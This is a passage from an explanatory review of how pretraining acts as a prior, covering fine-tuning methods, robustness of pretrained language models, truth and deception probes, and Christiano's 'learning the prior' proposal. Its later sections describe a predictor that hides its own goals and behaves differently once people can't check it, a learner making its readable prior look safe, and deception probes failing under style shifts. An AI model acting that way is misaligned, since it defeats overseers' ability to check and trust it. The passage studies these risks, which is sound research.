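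*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for finding manipulated regions in photographs. It measures performance by F1, which combines the share of manipulated pixels found with the share of flagged pixels that were manipulated. With a large and varied training set, a large DINOv3 encoder scored 0.847 with LoRA and 0.826 with full fine-tuning across the test collections. With little training data, full fine-tuning fell far behind. LoRA models also lost less accuracy on images processed after manipulation. The paper attributes this to the features that LoRA preserves. That explanation fits the distortion theory, but the experiments don't test the theory directly.

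Freezing the encoder completely can be worse than adapting it. *DINOFAS* (2026) tests how well a system detects attempts to fool face recognition, for example with a printed photograph, on datasets that weren't used in training. Compared with a frozen encoder, LoRA reduced the average of the rates at which the system accepts attacks and rejects real faces from 22.6% to 13.1% for DINOv2 and from 24.6% to 10.9% for DINOv3. DINOv3 was slightly worse than DINOv2 when frozen but better after adaptation, so a linear probe may not show which encoder will adapt best.

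Keeping the pretrained features intact can be harmful when they depend on irrelevant details, such as which hospital a tissue slide came from. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examines encoders for these slides, including Phikon-v2. Before fine-tuning, clusters of Phikon-v2's representations partly matched the slides' medical centres, with an agreement of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Their agreement with whether the slide showed cancer that had spread was 0.00. After fine-tuning, the clusters' agreement with the biological class was 0.67. Among 20 original and fine-tuned models, 8 of the 10 most robust were fine-tuned.

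Comparisons between methods are also sensitive to tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), where the task was to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, a better learning rate alone raised LoRA's score by 1.9 points. With tuned learning rates, LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally, at 84.5% and 84.1%. That test used ordinary data, as did *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), where LoRA averaged 74.5% and full fine-tuning 71.8% over 18 language models and 17 tasks. Both methods moved the representations of nearly all inputs in the same direction, so updating fewer weights doesn't guarantee a different kind of change.

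*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) combines LoRA with Bayesian averaging. It reports the best accuracy among the compared methods on five of six shifted question sets for language models, but its largest lead was only 1.5 points. The method also had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy on three of the four sets with large shifts.

Some evaluations of fine-tuned models don't include frozen or lightly tuned versions for comparison, so they can't show how much of a model's weakness came from fine-tuning. For example, in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) tested three fine-tuned image networks against two adversarial attacks and random noise, without this comparison. A ResNet-50 was 92.4% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and between 23% and 49% accurate under the adversarial attacks, depending on their strength.

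### What to measure before and after adaptation

Before adapting an encoder, engineers should fit a linear probe on the task's labels and record its accuracy on ordinary data, on shifted data and on the worst group. After adaptation, they should repeat these measurements on the same test images. If ordinary accuracy rises while shifted accuracy falls, the result matches what Kumar and colleagues found. Engineers should give each method the same tuning budget and should not use the shifted test images to choose settings.

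If a small labelled sample from the new conditions is available, a second probe can help locate the fault. Yuge Shi and colleagues fitted such probes to frozen encoders. Fitting one before adaptation and another afterwards, and testing both on separate shifted images, distinguishes four cases:

| Shifted-data probe on the original encoder | Shifted-data probe on the adapted encoder | Likely explanation if the adapted model fails |
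|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The features are available, but the task's head doesn't use them well |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Adaptation damaged the features |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Adaptation added useful features, but the head doesn't use them well |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Neither pretraining nor adaptation made the features available to a linear probe |

Engineers should also measure how far the representations of ordinary and shifted images move. Distances like those Kumar and colleagues calculated are enough, but a layer-by-layer comparison also shows where the change occurs. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) makes this comparison with centred kernel alignment, a score of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Full fine-tuning changed the deep layers more than LoRA did, but both left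 the first layer almost unchanged.

A large change isn't necessarily harmful, as the tissue slides show. Engineers should therefore also check what the representations encode, for example by testing how well a probe can identify the hospital and the disease before and after fine-tuning. If the hospital becomes harder to identify and the disease easier, fine-tuning has probably replaced a harmful prior with a better one.

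## Language model pretraining as a prior

BERT models learn to predict hidden words in a text, and GPT models learn to predict the next word. Engineers choose the text and, for BERT, the share of words to hide, but they don't choose any views for either model. The distinctions a language model learns therefore depend mostly on the text.

### What word prediction builds in

A model that predicts the next word has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the true frequencies. Distinguishing two passages lowers its loss only if different words tend to follow them. Suppose two openings of a film review are equally common. After the first, the next word is "recommended" 90% of the time and "disappointing" 10% of the time, and after the second, these percentages are reversed. A model that distinguishes the openings has an average loss of 0.47 bits on that word, compared with 1 bit for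 a model that doesn't. If the frequencies were 55% and 45%, distinguishing the openings would reduce the loss by only 0.007 bits.

The saving also depends on how often the distinction comes up. A distinction that saves 0.53 bits on one word in a thousand lowers the average loss by about 0.0005 bits per word, while one that saves 0.007 bits on one word in ten lowers it by 0.0007. A model with limited capacity could therefore gain more from learning a common habit of style than from learning a rare fact.

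Word prediction has no augmentation like colour distortion to specify in advance which differences the model should ignore. Typing errors make further typing errors more likely, and a formal sentence makes another formal sentence more likely, so representing style as well as meaning helps the model predict words. The loss also doesn't treat a sentence and its paraphrase as a positive pair, so it doesn't directly reward giving them similar vectors.

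Hiding words does create a preference, though. In the framework of Zhai and colleagues, it favours features that the model can still infer from the masked sentence. If a feature depends on a single word, such as "not", masking 15% of the words hides it 15% of the time. If any of three words reveals the feature, masking hides it only 0.3% of the time. BERT's objective should therefore favour topics, which many words reveal, over details that depend on one word.

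### Pretrained transformers on unfamiliar text

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of robustness in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They compared 13 models on seven datasets, training each model on one kind of text and testing it on another. The older models included bag-of-words classifiers, which ignore word order, and LSTMs, which read a text word by word and keep a running memory.

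The table gives results for two tasks. In the first, models classify film reviews as positive or negative. They are trained on long reviews by the public (IMDb) and tested on short ones by critics (SST-2). In the second, models rate how similar two sentences are. They are trained on image captions and tested on video captions. Scores for the second task are correlations with the reference ratings, multiplied by 100.

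| Model | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, shifted | Similarity, ordinary | Similarity, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 83.5% | 77.5% | 61.2 | 6.1 |
| LSTM with word2vec vectors | 89.9% | 63.7% | 75.7 | 38.3 |
| Convolutional network with word2vec vectors | 91.0% | 83.0% | 81.8 | 62.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% | 91.8 | 89.5 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% | 94.2 | 94.3 |

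On the film reviews, BERT and the convolutional network had nearly the same accuracy without a distribution shift. If the shift from the public's reviews to the critics' had reduced both models' odds of a correct answer by the same factor, BERT would have scored about 84.4% on the critics' reviews. It scored 87.6%, which suggests some effective robustness. In the opposite direction, from critics to the public, both models lost 4.4 points, and BERT did slightly worse than expected by the same calculation.

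Pretrained transformers were also better at recognising unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues took classifiers trained on the critics' reviews and treated low confidence as a sign of an outlier, such as a newsgroup post. The average AUROC was 49.3% for the LSTM with word2vec vectors, no better than guessing, and 88.1% for BERT Base.

Larger models weren't consistently more robust. When trained on headlines and tested on sentences from a different news collection, BERT Base lost 17.1 points and BERT Large lost 24.7. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text than BERT, lost 15.8.

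Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, since BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens and GloVe from about 840 billion. GloVe supplies only one fixed vector per word, whereas BERT's pretraining trains a whole network to represent each word in context. Most of the older models used pretraining too, but only for their word vectors. Because the comparison doesn't include a transformer trained from scratch, it can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture.

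The advantage may also depend on clean data. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared 10 models and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when exposed to noisy data.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) included the missing control, a BERT network with random starting weights. It covered two tasks in which shared words are a misleading clue.

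In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Sentence pairs that share many words usually have the label "follows", so a model can do well by counting shared words. The HANS test contains pairs for which this fails. For example, "The vet who called the owner fed the cat" doesn't imply "The owner fed the cat". In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The PAWS test contains pairs such as "Is a cat smarter than a dog?" and "Is a dog smarter than a cat?".

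| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT Base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base, pretrained | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped a great deal on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. RoBERTa Base has the same architecture as BERT Base but was pretrained on ten times as much text, and it scored 11.6 points higher on HANS.

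The improvement on HANS came from rare examples in the labelled data. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, every word of the second sentence occurs in the first but the second doesn't follow, as in the hard HANS cases. Tu and colleagues removed the pairs labelled "doesn't follow" whose sentences shared the most words. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, like the network trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random pairs didn't have this effect. But 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, many more than the 727 with complete overlap, so the models must also have learned from pairs with partial overlap.

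In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues trained BERT Base on QQP together with several related datasets, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they then removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Removing 727 counterexamples from MNLI, one of the additional datasets, made little difference. The additional data had mainly helped the network learn from the few counterexamples in QQP.

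Some counterexamples are harder to learn from than others. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on nearly 12,000 examples of each test, every model soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. HANS was generated from a handful of templates, while PAWS sentences are more than twice as long on average and have more complex grammar.

Longer fine-tuning also helped. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, and most of its improvement came after MNLI accuracy had levelled off. This happened because the network took longer to fit the counterexamples. In vision, by contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning could damage features needed for shifted images.

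These results seem to conflict with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with biased data, but the measures differ. Tu and colleagues report plain accuracy, and pretraining also raised ordinary accuracy on MNLI by almost 17 points. Pretraining probably also supplied features of sentence structure, which made the correct rule learnable from few examples. Without those examples, the network still had these features, but training on the labels did little to make it use them.

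### Do truth probes survive a shift?

Recent studies ask whether a probe can tell from a language model's internal vectors that a statement is true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models from four families. They altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, negating them, changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the result was by its perplexity:

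PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log p(*u*ᵢ | *u*₁, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁) ),

where *u*₁ to *u*_N are the statement's tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For OLMo models, whose pretraining text is public, statements with higher perplexity did tend to contain phrases that were rarer in that text.

Three kinds of probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but all three got worse as perplexity rose. The same happened on three other collections of questions, most steeply on MMLU, which has exam-style questions in many subjects. The decline on MMLU persisted even when Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. Larger Llama models were no more robust, and may have been less so.

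The two probes on internal vectors were trained and tested on the altered statements, so, like the shifted-data probes of Yuge Shi and colleagues, they test what the representation makes available, not whether a probe transfers. Their failure fits the account of word prediction above, because the objective does not require a misspelled statement to have the same representation as the original. But some alterations may also damage the content, since heavy typing errors can make a name unreadable and machine translation can change the meaning. The results are therefore good evidence that these probes depend on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that the models' knowledge does.

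Other probes fail simply because their training examples are too similar. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) tested linear probes that detect deceptive output in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. With standard training, the probes on the largest model fell to chance when the style changed. When the training set included varied styles, the average AUROC on unseen styles was about 0.98 for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model. The varied styles serve the same purpose as altered views in vision, but engineers add them when they train the probe.

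Probes can also transfer without such help. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of factual errors on one set of questions and tested it on another, using one fixed layer of a Qwen model. The detector's AUROC was mostly between 72% and 88% when it used only the question, and between 75% and 93% when it also used the answer. A new set of questions may be a milder shift than garbled text.

A probe can also learn the wrong concept, a problem that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines for probes trained where a model answers truthfully. Let *t* be +1 if a statement is correct and −1 if it isn't, and let *o* be +1 if the model will endorse the statement and −1 if it won't. A probe might compute

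score = α*t* + (1 − α)*o*.

When the model answers truthfully, *o* equals *t*, so the score is *t* for every α and the training data can't determine α. When the model answers falsely, *o* is −*t* and the score is (2α − 1)*t*, so the probe is right only if α is greater than ½.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that in a 2024 experiment with fine-tuned models, probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer when the models answered untruthfully, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Probes trained with correct labels on the untruthful cases worked nearly as well as they did on truthful cases, so the information was still present.

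### Questions that people can't check

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, considers questions whose answers nobody knows. He imagines a dataset *D* of questions with known answers and a new set *D*\* of questions without them. For example, *D* might contain forecasts from the past few years, and *D*\* might contain questions about the next few.

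The usual method is to train a network on *D* and apply it to *D*\*. Many networks fit *D*, and the training method has an implicit prior that determines which one engineers get. It may favor the network with the smallest weights, or the one that gradient descent finds most easily. Christiano objects that neither criterion resembles how a person would decide what to believe after learning everything in *D*. Suppose one network reports what is true and another reports what a human grader would think is true. If the graders were right about every question in *D*, the two networks give the same answers on *D*, and only the implicit prior determines which one answers the questions in *D*\*.

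More data may not solve this. Christiano illustrates the point with universal priors, which give some probability to every pattern that a computer program could produce. For a universal prior P and any computable rival Q, there is a constant *c* such that

P(*x*) > *c* Q(*x*) for all data *x*.

Taking logarithms shows that P's total loss exceeds Q's by less than log(1/*c*), however much data arrives. If *c* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is less than 100 bits. But this bound applies only to errors on answers that eventually arrive, and in *D*\* the answers may never arrive.

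Christiano also worries that a learner with a poor prior will find a better one inside its own hypotheses. He imagines a programming language in which every character must appear ten times, so a 1,000-character program would need 10,000. It could be shorter to write an interpreter for a better language, using perhaps 2,000 characters, and then write the 1,000-character program in that language. Similarly, the simplest good predictor might contain a reasoner that has its own goals and predicts well only because that serves them. Once people can't check its predictions, it may behave differently, perhaps catastrophically. Christiano considers this a huge obstacle in theory but says it is unclear how serious it is in practice.

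The language model experiments support the first part of his argument, because without counterexamples the pretrained networks followed a rule about shared words that no annotator would endorse. The truth probes are closer to his concern, because "correct" and "what the model will say" can match on every training example. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a more worrying case, in which fine-tuning a coding model on insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal advice.

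These experiments don't cover questions whose answers people can't check. Tu and colleagues could identify the failures because they had labels for HANS, and the remedy was more labelled counterexamples, which nobody can supply without knowing the answers. The experiments also don't test whether networks contain reasoners with goals, because a network that counts shared words makes mistakes without having a goal.

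### A prior that people can read

Christiano proposes replacing the implicit prior with an explicit one. If *D* were small, a person could study it and then answer a random sample of the questions in *D*\*. A network trained to imitate those answers could then answer the rest. The network would only have to generalise between questions of the same kind, and the person would do the reasoning that connects *D* to *D*\*.

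For a large *D*, the person relies on a text *Z* instead, which might contain background facts, rules for extrapolating trends and estimates of important quantities. The person judges how plausible *Z* is and predicts the answer *y* to each question *x* on the assumption that *Z* is true. A network *f* learns to imitate these predictions, and an optimiser searches for the *Z* that maximises

log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, *Z*),

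where the sum is over the examples in *D*. This has the same form as the Bayesian loss for a network's weights, with a readable text in place of the weights.

In the pet photographs, one *Z* might describe the animals and another contain the rule "indoors means cat". If the rule predicts labels with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its average loss is 0.33 (in natural logarithms). A description of the animals with 99% for both has a loss of 0.06, so over 1,000 photographs the data strongly favour it. If the photographs had no exceptions to the rule, both could fit equally well. The choice would then depend on the person's judgement that rooms don't define cats, rather than on which feature a network learns more easily.

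To compete with ordinary training, the method needs more than a few pages of text, which can't hold everything a large network learns. Christiano therefore allows *Z* to be as large as a library. Two models could debate what *Z* implies about a question, citing short passages for a person to judge. Another model would produce parts of *Z* on request, because nobody could write out the whole text.

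This makes *Z* much harder to inspect. In the most developed version, the optimiser finds a compact vector, and a model turns it into readable text piece by piece. In a later discussion with readers, Christiano said he expected *Z* to be roughly as large as the network's weights. He added that *Z* might even have to resemble those weights to compete with an ordinary network, and conceded that this might only restate the original problem. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a simplified account of the method, describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

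Readers also questioned whether people could verify the result. One suggested that a long *Z* might carry information in patterns that people don't understand. Christiano replied that *Z* exists only to help a person make predictions, so it has to remain readable to a person, with or without help from models. Another reader argued that a harmful learner would have a strong incentive to make its *Z* look safe.

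Rare failures are a further problem. Suppose a network gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10*N*), and engineers check *N* answers before using it for 10*N* more. The network has about a 90% chance of passing every check and a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in use. Christiano agreed that his method controls only average quality and that failures this rare need a separate remedy. He also expects an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because it would still only imitate human judgements.
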